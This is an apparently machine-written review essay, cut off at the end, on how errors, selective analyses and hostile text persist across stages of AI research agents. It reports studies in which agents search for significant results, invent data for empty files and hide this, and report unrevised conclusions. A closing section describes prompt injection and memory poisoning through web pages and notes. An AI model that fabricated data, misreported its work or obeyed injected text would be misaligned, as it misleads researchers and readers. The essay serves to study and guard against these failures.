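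With an effect size of 0.4, the formula asks for 98 people per group, and the researcher sets aside the records of 100. With 0.2, it would have asked for about 393. The chance that the smaller study detects the true effect is

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} - 1.96\right) = \Phi\left(0.2\sqrt{50} - 1.96\right) \approx 0.29$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The researcher believes that the study has 80% power, but it has 29%.

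The most likely outcome is therefore a null result. The agent then writes in the draft that the study had an 80% chance of detecting the loss that Paper A reported, and that it found no effect. The steps after the copying mistake add no errors of their own. The sample-size formula is right, the code runs, and the p-value matches the data. A colleague who reruns the analysis will get the same answer.

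A careful draft could limit the damage by reporting the 95% confidence interval, even if no one found the mistake. With 100 people per group, the interval extends about 21 minutes on either side of the estimate. If the estimate equaled the true loss of 15 minutes, the interval would run from a gain of 6 minutes to a loss of 36. Readers could then see that the study couldn't rule out a loss of half an hour.

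In the other 29% of cases, the study finds a significant loss only because its estimate came out above 21 minutes. That estimate overstates the true loss by at least a third and is likely to look like support for the copied figure of 30.

The correct number would also have changed the design. The hospital has records for only 300 night workers, and even a study that used all of them, with 300 day workers for comparison, would have had just 69% power. The researcher might have looked for a second hospital. The agent won't suggest this at any later stage, because according to the sample-size calculation the hospital has plenty of records.

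The mistake can survive in two ways. An agent may pass on the number 0.4 without its source, so later agents and readers can't check it. Or it may save 0.4 in its notes and treat it as established fact whenever it needs an effect size. Carrying more state helps with the lost source, because the agent can keep a link to the table in Paper A alongside the number. But it can make the reuse worse, because more stages can use the wrong number.

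### How often agents recover

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 real runs of agents working on software, computer tasks and bioinformatics. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong.

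Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This is strong evidence that the steps aren't independent, but it doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because an agent will take many wrong steps on a hard task anyway.

Recovery depended largely on feedback. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents on computer tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The science agents did badly at both noticing mistakes and solving tasks, although there were only 102 science runs. A wrong effect size is more like the science cases, because a sample-size formula returns a result for either 0.2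 or 0.4 without an error message.

Failed runs often end without any visible problem. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct on its own. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that high-level mistakes by agents working across several computer applications went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and that 60% were noticed only at the final step.

Some evidence from search agents, however, suggests that a false claim seldom sends the search in a wrong direction. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined six systems that search the web and write reports, using 100 tasks chosen because they tend to produce false claims. Between 22% and 32% of the systems' claims were fabricated or cited a source that didn't support them. But in the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions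 built on an earlier false claim. False claims can still go straight into the report, and this measure of planned actions doesn't capture that.

#### Whether later agents repair earlier mistakes

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested what happens when one agent reviews another's answer. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and answered the question again, and a critic made the final choice. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and recorded whether each agent corrected wrong answers or made correct ones wrong.

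Barrak concludes that most lasting failures begin with the planner, but the counts for AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, show that this depends on the model. When GPT-4o was the planner, 213 of its 526 answers were wrong, but the reported accuracies imply that only 84 were still wrong at the end. When Gemini was the planner, 58 of 789 answers were wrong at first and 57 at the end. Later agents fixed most of GPT-4o's mistakes but made almost no net difference to Gemini's, probably because questions too hard for Gemini, the best model, were also too hard for the agents reviewing its answers.

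These agents could all see the original question, so each could try to solve it afresh. An agent that drafts a paper from a table of results can do the same only if it also has the data and the sources.

Barrak also attributes large improvements to structured handoffs, in which agents pass validated outputs in a fixed format. On programming questions, three copies of Claude reached 97.64% accuracy with structured handoffs and 61.42% without them. But in the structured version, Claude got about 96% right as the planner, before any handoff, compared with 54% when it answered alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as a different prompt or a better way of reading the model's answers.

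### Losing the source at a handoff

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a pipeline of four agents. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the narrative for consistency. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the text that the previous one wrote, so it can't go back to the filings.

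In one example, the Researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. The Writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the result because it is internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar ran their experiments on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions and known answers about company filings. They altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output before it reached the Analyst. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

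#### Finding the errors at each stage

The first experiment compared two ways of finding the altered numbers. In the first, GPT-4o acted as a judge and looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct answers. In the second, a program compared numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original output.

| Output of | Errors found by the judge | Errors found by the numeric checker |
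|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

At least one of the two methods detected each of the 346 errors at some stage, but both missed 82 of them (23.7%) in the final output. Detection fell most when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones.

Stronger judges caught more of the errors, but not all of them. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's output to four other models, which found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors. The models were better at catching wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts, because adding several points to a percentage often makes it implausible, while costs of $71.2 billion are believable for Boeing. An effect size of 0.4 is as believable as one of 0.2, so a judge without access to Paper A would have little reason to question it.

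#### Checking at the end or at every handoff

The next experiment ran three versions of the pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. The first had no checks, and the second had a numeric check after the Reviewer. The third had a gate after every agent, which flagged wrong values and gave the next agent replacements.

| Measure | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
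| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The reports with gates were less consistent, and Singh and Pawar trace this mainly to gaps in the text. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong number but didn't put in the right one. Some of the difference is probably also noise. The scores for the first two versions differ by 0.28, even though the check at the end couldn't change a report.

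Singh and Pawar describe the process as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. They take the share of errors that each gate missed as the probability $s_k$ of escaping at that point, and multiply:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{3} s_k = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

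They conclude from the last factor that an error is nearly irreversible once it becomes part of a narrative. They recommend putting most of the effort into the first gate, and say that the timing of a system's checks matters more than whether it checks at all.

#### Does timing explain the difference?

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The gates could get errors corrected, but the final check could only report them because no agent came after it. The difference between 58.4% and 16.2% is therefore mostly due to whether errors were corrected. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the Writer with the correct figures.

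The 89.3% probability of escape is also doubtful. The third gate caught 10.7% of the errors, but this appears to be a share of all 346, and the pipeline had already removed all but 24.6% of those. If so, the third gate caught about 43% of the errors that reached it (10.7/24.6), and the probability of escape was closer to 57%.

The three gates caught mostly the same errors. The first gate alone caught 75.4% of them, and all three together caught 76.9%. The other 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice the 10.6% we get by multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the gates catch errors independently. The measured survival rate of 16.2% is closer to the formula's figure, but only because a later agent sometimes leaves out the wrong number, which removes the error without a check.

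Part of the fall in detection in the first experiment may also come from such omissions rather than from errors becoming harder to see, because a checker can't find a wrong number that is no longer in the text. In the version without gates, about a third of the wrong numbers had disappeared by the time the Writer finished, though conclusions the Analyst had drawn from them could still remain.

The numeric checker's own result is the strongest evidence against the idea that mistakes are nearly irreversible. Without any gates, it still found 65.0% of the errors in the Writer's text and 67.1% in the final output. A checker with the reference values could therefore still find about two thirds of the errors so that they could be corrected, but the later agents lacked the source.

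It still makes sense to check the first handoff, because three other agents haven't yet built on the mistake and the raw number is easy to compare with the filing. But the study doesn't show that a late check must fail. In the night-shift study, someone who sees only the finished draft can't tell that 0.4 should be 0.2, but if the draft keeps a link to the table in Paper A, they can look up the number even on the last day of the project.

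#### What a numeric check can't see

This kind of checking is unusually easy in finance because a filing contains a definite figure for costs. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that detection rates may differ in medicine or law, and they didn't test errors below 5%, which would be harder to catch.

Research papers also contain mistakes that involve no numbers. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports an audit of a paper that an earlier version of the system wrote. All nine references existed, but the paper described one method incorrectly and credited a survey with a classification that it doesn't use. Several sentences presented a hypothesis as a finding. Correcting these mistakes wouldn't have changed any results, so a check on the numbers would have missed them. Interpretation may need a different kind of check from calculation, which would fit the lower accuracy of Kosmos's synthesis statements.

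Kong and colleagues describe a more general weakness of pipelines. Nothing guarantees that a stage will faithfully represent or properly check what the previous stage produced, so it can write a wrong sentence even when the file it received is complete.

### Working from earlier mistakes

A model may also work less accurately when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model has a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

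The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the result doesn't just reflect wrong totals carried forward. Larger models coped better with long histories but remained sensitive to the errors in them.

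Earlier mistakes didn't make Qwen3 models less accurate when the models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models less likely to continue a pattern. The models also couldn't see their reasoning from previous turns, and seemed to treat each turn independently.

However, reasoning didn't protect models from earlier mistakes in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and told them to check the attempts before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On a set of hard competition problems from 2024, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5% when given one failed attempt, while GPT-5 barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 dropped from 87.5%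 to 81.7%.

Telling the models that an earlier attempt was wrong didn't stop it from lowering their accuracy. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were still structured like the failed ones. Asking a model to rewrite or filter the attempts first recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

The two studies' results probably differ because they put different material in the context. Sinha and colleagues inserted short answers to earlier turns, while Cheng and colleagues inserted complete arguments about the problem the model was trying to solve. A research agent's record of failed analyses resembles the complete arguments. The record can stop the agent from repeating a failed regression, but it may also keep the next attempt too close to the last one. Keeping a short note on what failed and why might be safer than keeping the full attempt,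 though neither study tested this.

#### A counter that stayed wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a wrong value can persist even in a trivial task. With reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen3-8B processed a series of records and wrote down how many it had seen. It counted perfectly for 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

In each of 20 new runs, Serval changed one number in the model's history, at or just after step 100, to ten more than the true count. All 20 continued from the wrong number, and none returned to the right one. When a message before each record gave the last correct count, all 20 recovered within two steps.

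The model had kept its perfect record by adding one to the previous number, not by checking the count, so it was right only as long as the previous number was. Similarly, when an agent copies 0.4 from its notes into a calculation and then into a draft, the repetition doesn't confirm the figure. Serval's remedy also needed an outside program that had the correct value, and a research project has no equivalent unless the agent or the researcher goes back to the source.

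### Storing a mistake as a fact

Files and databases can carry an error further than the context can, because they outlast it. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MemDoctor* by planting errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations with images. For comparison, they also ran each case with the sentences in the records reordered but no facts changed.

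The planted errors looked like valid evidence when they reached the answers, and they did the most harm when no other record contained the fact. In all, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them, and most of the rest were due to chance or also went wrong in the comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that a false record can cause a false answer.

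The researchers could trace 394 of the assistant's own mistakes to a stage, and 62% of them began before it started composing its answer, when it wrote, updated or retrieved a record. A reader who checked the answer against the stored record would often find that they agreed despite the mistake.

Deleting a false record only partly repairs the damage. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents on 150 tasks with a correct record, a corrupted record, or no record. A single corrupted record made the agents less successful and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm, but the agents still did much worse than with the correct record because they lacked information they needed. If the researcher deletes the 0.4, the agent still has no effect size for its sample-size calculation.

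A record can also become false after the agent stores it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents whose earlier experience no longer applies to the task. The agents succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, so the length of the history was not the main problem. More experience made the agents rely on it more, whether or not it was still valid.

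*MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes the same habit in coding agents. It examines 115 failures in which memory visibly shaped the wrong decision, all on tasks the agent could solve without memory. The agents tended to follow a remembered solution without checking whether it suited the task, and some kept following it when new evidence contradicted it.

#### How an error can return after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent relearns its own mistake. The agent stores a faulty rule, follows it in a new task, and records what it did. When it later draws lessons from that record, it arrives at the faulty rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the cycle, because the record still contains the actions the rule influenced.

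The night-shift study could produce such a cycle. Suppose the agent's notes say that night workers lose 30 minutes of sleep, and the underpowered study gives a significant estimate of 25 minutes. The agent records this as confirmation. If someone later corrects the note about Paper A, the new estimate will still look like independent evidence of a large effect, even though the copying mistake led to the small sample that made an exaggerated estimate likely.

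To break the cycle, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou built a system that keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes. When it needs guidance, it infers rules from those records and discards them after the task. They compared it with three other memory systems, which stored only records, only rules, or both. The new system did best in eight of the nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models.

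Comparing a system that stores only records with one that stores both records and rules is simpler, because neither produces temporary guidance. Adding stored rules lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. For example, with the model Llama-4-Scout on simulated science experiments, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%. Faulty rules may not be the only reason, since the rules also take up limited context space that the records could use. The evidence for the cycle itself is also weaker, because it consists of associations between older and newer rules.

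### Keeping the evidence with the claim

An agent on a project of several weeks can't discard all its conclusions, because it would have to start again each day. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, kept the conclusions and linked them to the evidence. Their system, WikiTrace, stores short lessons from past tasks, each linked to an explanation of why the task succeeded or failed and to the complete record of the attempt.

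WikiTrace scored an average of 90.2 points, compared with 87.0 for a version that had the same lessons but no links and no instruction to consult the evidence. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the other version.

Random variation accounts for much of this figure, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when the researchers reran it without memory. For a more direct measure, a model judged the cause of each failure on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It attributed 26 failures in the version without links, and 13 in WikiTrace, to wrong or inapplicable lessons. The counts are small and depend on the model's judgment, but they suggest that links to evidence can limit the reuse of errors as well as prevent the loss of sources.

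A link to the evidence helps only if the agent opens it. In the three benchmarks set in simulated text worlds, WikiTrace's agent consulted the evidence in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The agent was instructed to consult it when a lesson lacked detail, contradicted another lesson or came from a failed task, and whenever an action failed. A note that gives Paper A's effect size as 0.4 would meet none of these conditions, because it is specific, nothing in the notes contradicts it, and the sample-size calculation runs without an error.

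## Can knowing the results distort the rest of the study?

Correct information can also do harm if a researcher has it when making a decision that should be made without it. Even an honest researcher who knows which definition of sleep gives a significant result will find it hard to choose a definition on its merits. Research methods therefore include safeguards to keep results from influencing earlier decisions. An agent that keeps the whole project in one working state can easily bypass them.

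### Barriers between stages

In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated record of their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results. In a blinded analysis, outcomes or group labels stay hidden or scrambled until the analyst has finalized the method. With held-out data, researchers don't look at the data until they have settled on one hypothesis to test.

The night-shift study could use all three. The researcher could register the hypothesis that night workers sleep less over 24 hours. The hospital could shuffle the shift labels in the 400 exploratory records, so that the agent would have to decide how to treat missing Sundays without seeing how its choice affects the estimate. The hypothesis would then be tested once on the 200 held-out records. With the labels restored, the agent could also search the exploratory records for new ideas, because a pattern that arose there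 by chance is unlikely to recur in the held-out ones.

These barriers guard against two practices in particular. One is hypothesising after the results are known, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named HARKing in 1998. It means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first. The other is selective reporting, which means running several analyses and publishing only the favourable ones. Searching for statistically significant results this way is called p-hacking.

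Suppose the agent tests 20 unrelated outcomes, and night work affects none of them. The chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the agent tests one of its findings on the held-out file, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% again, but if it tests all 20, the chance is back at 64%.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) made this problem widely known by showing how much the rate of false positives can rise when researchers make ordinary choices without disclosing them. Gelman and Loken pointed out in 2014 that even a single test can mislead if different data would have led the analyst to choose a different test.

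Gunsilius and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two probabilities. A test of a hypothesis *q* that the analyst fixed in advance satisfies

$$\Pr(p_q \leq 0.05) \leq 0.05$$

when there is no effect. But a reader sees the test only because the agent selected it, so the relevant probability is

$$\Pr(p_q \leq 0.05 \mid Q = q)$$

where *Q* is the analysis that the agent chose. This can be much higher. In one of their examples, a program looks at six independent outcomes, reports the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one at random. Its chance of a false positive is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8\,(1 - 0.95^6)$, or about 22%.

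### How a result could reach the literature review

Suppose the night-shift agent finds that night workers sleep 12 minutes less over 24 hours, which isn't a significant difference. Its notes still contain Paper B, which counted only night-time sleep. The difference is large and significant by that definition, because night workers are at work during the night. The agent could switch to this definition, cite Paper B as precedent and change the hypothesis in the draft to "night workers get less night-time sleep".

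The finished paper would look coherent. A coding assistant with only the data could also have tried the second definition, but it would not have had Paper B to justify the switch or an introduction to rewrite.

### Agents that search for significance

Gunsilius and colleagues tested how readily agents search for significant results. They simulated 100 datasets from a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. They asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression.

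GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each once would produce at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets, so GPT-6-Luna must also have varied the participants or the regression.

The tests were sound. In related runs, the programs that GPT-6-Luna wrote gave false positives only 4% to 6% of the time on fresh data with no effect. The problem was choosing among the tests after seeing the results. The prompt encouraged this, and there would have been much less to choose from if the researcher had named one outcome in advance.

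The other three agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run (medians between 312 and 378). But none of the four agents ever gave the corrected p-value as its headline result, and that value appeared in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

A second experiment used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of a minimum-wage increase and employment in fast-food restaurants. GPT-6-Luna ran about 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants, with instructions to give the most statistically compelling finding. In 97.9% of runs, it tried an analysis before writing any script. It chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result.

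In 23.5% of runs, the agent edited its final analysis script after starting to write the report. This is the closest the study comes to showing a draft influencing an analysis, although some of the edits may only have fixed errors. AI reviewers judged 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, so checking each final analysis on its own would have revealed little.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no such preference on the same data. In one run it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. But the same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task doesn't reliably predict good behaviour on another.

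All of this searching took place within the analysis, so an agent that forgot everything afterward could have done it just as well.

### Replaying the agent's choice

Researchers can't make a colleague forget the data, but they can start an agent again from the beginning. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value:

1. They run the agent's final code on random subsets of the data and divide the subsets into favourable ones, where the p-value is no larger than the original, and the rest.
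2. They give subsets of both kinds to fresh agents with the original prompt.
3. They record how often the fresh agents choose the original analysis.

The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

where *p* is the original p-value, $a_1$ is the share of fresh agents that choose the analysis on favourable subsets, and $a_0$ is the share that choose it on the others. If the two shares are equal, the p-value doesn't change. In the minimum-wage study, *p* was 0.025, $a_1$ was 12.6% and $a_0$ was 7.2%, which gives 0.043.

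In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. But when the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant effect only 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. Preregistration is therefore the better choice when the researcher already knows the question.

Replay also works only if the researcher wrote the prompt without using the data and gave no feedback on the results. In a project of several weeks, a researcher normally reads interim results and changes the instructions, and replaying the agent can't undo that.

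An agent's own account of its choice cannot replace this kind of check. In another experiment, a fictional pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent estimated effects on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although that result was a poor fit for the client. During the search, it had called its extra regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But fresh agents were 2.4 times as likely to choose the same analysis on favourable subsets as they were overall.

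### Choosing a study by its test score

Machine-learning researchers also hold out some of their data. They train a model on one part, choose between versions on a second part, called the validation set, and use the test set only for the final evaluation. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow this order. Both systems produce several versions of a study and then select one to develop or report.

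For each project, the researchers ranked five versions by their training and validation scores. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, the researchers reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. Each system made 200 selections per condition.

| System | Version chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
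| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same versions in both conditions. Only those scores changed, so the experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect. It doesn't show how often the problem distorts a real paper, because test and validation scores usually don't move in opposite directions.

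This failure depends on what the system carries forward. Both systems passed test results to the step that selects a version, and their developers could prevent the bias by leaving those results out.

### When the conclusion changes but the estimates don't

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already answered this question with the same data. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a prompt telling it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Each run included a written plan, an analysis and a conclusion.

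Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of the 20 neutral runs and in 18 of the other 20. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. Codex reached 3 supporting conclusions in the neutral runs and 5 in the others.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to plans that omitted a decision rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Eleven of the neutral plans contained a rule, compared with eight of the others. Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

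| Prompt | Plans with a rule that led to support | Plans without a rule that led to support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Select supporting results | 6 to 8 of 8 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

The ranges in the second row follow from the reported minimum of 10 and the total of 18. Most of the runs that kept a rule therefore reached the requested conclusion anyway. Some used easier rules, and one introduced a new rule after it had the estimates, on the grounds that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the right direction.

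The bias came from an instruction the agent had from the start, so it isn't an example of results changing an earlier hypothesis. But it weakens the case for relying on a stored plan, since the agent still has to apply the decision rule.

### Inventing data to finish the task

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. In three scenarios, the data file was empty or nearly empty, and the right response was to stop and explain why. Seven models attempted each scenario three times under two prompts. One prompt told them not to stop, ask questions or report failure, and the other left these instructions out.

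| Outcome, out of 63 runs | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Agent didn't disclose the synthetic data | 20.6% | 3.2% |

The pressure had almost no effect on whether the agents invented data, but it had a large effect on whether they admitted it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a table of machine-sensor readings with column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics for four machines that didn't exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule.

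These agents had ordinary tools and a single task, so the behaviour doesn't require memory of earlier stages. It also occurs in models that aren't working as agents. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked models the same question in different formats. In free text, GPT-5.5 correctly said 98% of the time that it had no data on replies, but when a form required an entry for the replies' sentiment, it invented one in all 40 attempts. Structured handoffs between agents could cause the same problem if they have a required field for an effect size and no good way to leave it empty.

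Persistence matters once invented data are saved to disk, because a later agent may find a well-formed file with a plausible name and no sign that its contents are synthetic. Luo and colleagues found something close to this in a test for cheating. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset, so a system that hadn't looked at the test answers should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system they tested had looked, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs. In these and two others, it had used a subset of the data or made its own, and the final papers didn't always mention this.

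Neither study found an agent peeking at test data. Yang and colleagues also found no selective reporting of favourable metrics, whereas the simulated employment trials produced false positives. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used only three scenarios for each kind of misconduct, and the prompt in the employment trials asked for one compelling finding.

Recording a flaw in the working notes may not improve the conclusion. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study by Fei and colleagues of 800 agent runs. In 82.5% of analyses, the agent found a flaw during its own review and still reported the unrevised conclusion. This resembles the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test, except that here the agent had already identified the problem and its state contained the criticism.

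Zhou's own system accepts a number in a report only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool, in the original request, or at a stated place in a cited paper. It rejects results from synthetic data. This check should stop many invented values, but it can't stop selective reporting, because a p-value chosen from 300 real ones can still be traced to an accepted source.

### People do it too, but agents leave logs

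Human researchers chose among their results long before they had agents. Among the 73 human teams in the immigration study, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues found that teams opposed to immigration produced slightly more negative estimates on average than neutral teams. When the researchers gave the agents an anti-immigration belief without asking for supporting results, the average estimates barely changed.

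People can also use an agent to search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes company staff who used an agent to analyse product experiments. Some asked whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as dropping unfavourable days. Analysts' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone could make, and the agent removed that limit. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about studies in which AI agents are the subjects, where thousands of configurations may be defensible and each extra one takes seconds and costs pennies.

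The advantage of an agent is that it can leave a complete record. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of fault in automated research, using 200 projects for each. Half of the projects contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The share of cases of selection by test results that it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

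That is a large improvement, but the model is not yet a dependable screening test. With full records, it still flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the fault. If one paper in ten had the fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would actually have it. The researchers also planted some of the faults, and accidental ones may look different.

Logs help only if they include the analyses that the agent discarded. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), typical research pipelines don't record them. Compaction can make this worse if the harness deletes the original history, since a summary that mentions only the successful regression hides how many others the agent tried. In the night-shift study, the log would also need to show when the agent opened the held-out file, especially if compaction had removed the instruction to leave it closed.

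### What persistence adds

Using a separate tool for each stage would not prevent p-hacking or invented data, because both can happen within one stage. HARKing is different because it requires knowing the results when writing the hypothesis. A persistent agent can use the results this way without being asked to, as in the example with Paper B.

None of these experiments measures how often agents do this. A suitable test would give two groups of agents the same data, question and preregistered hypothesis. One group would write the introduction before seeing any results, and the other would write it with the full analysis in its working state. If the second group changed the hypothesis more often, and did so mainly when the original test had failed, persistent state would be the likely cause.

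The same test suggests a way to use persistence selectively. After exploring the 400 records, an agent can write its plan to a file, and the harness can start a fresh agent with the plan and the held-out data but none of the exploratory results. This kind of blinding is hard to arrange for a researcher who has spent three weeks with the data.

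## Can hostile text read in one stage act in a later one?

An agent that searches the web for a literature review may read text written to influence it. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in a document as an instruction. The document could be a web page, a PDF or a dataset's README file, and the text may be invisible to human readers. Memory poisoning occurs when false or hostile content enters an agent's long-term memory, such as its notes or a database. Honest mistakes can also persist there, but an attacker can word a false record so that it survives.

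### From a web page to the project's notes

Suppose the agent in the night-shift study opens a web page with a hidden instruction to exclude certain sleep records. Its summary of the page lists the exclusion as a recommended step, and the harness saves that summary with the project's notes. Weeks later, the analysis agent finds the step among the researcher's own decisions and writes code that drops those records. The page's author never had access to the hospital's data, and the agent that read the page may not have had it either.

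In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu argue that research agents are unusually exposed to hostile text because "the corpus is the input". They routinely read papers, datasets and code by strangers. An instruction in a paper could bias a literature summary, and one in a README could lead the analysis agent to leave out inconvenient rows. Neither manipulation would be visible in the finished paper, and Feng and Liu think that most current systems don't keep detailed enough logs to reveal them.

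With a separate search tool, the effect usually ends with the session unless a person carries the biased summary on, and that person probably remembers that it came from a web search. Persistence matters most under three conditions:

- The content survives summarising.
- The summary no longer shows where the content came from.
- The later stage can do more than the earlier one, such as run code, read private data or submit text.

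Compaction offers little protection, because summaries tend to keep whatever seems necessary for the task, and hostile text can be written to seem necessary. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example from office work, in which an agent saves an instruction from an imported note as a default rule. In a later session, the agent writes the expense summary that the user wants but names the wrong company as the recipient. Because the task looks complete, the user has little reason to check.

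### How often stored text acts later

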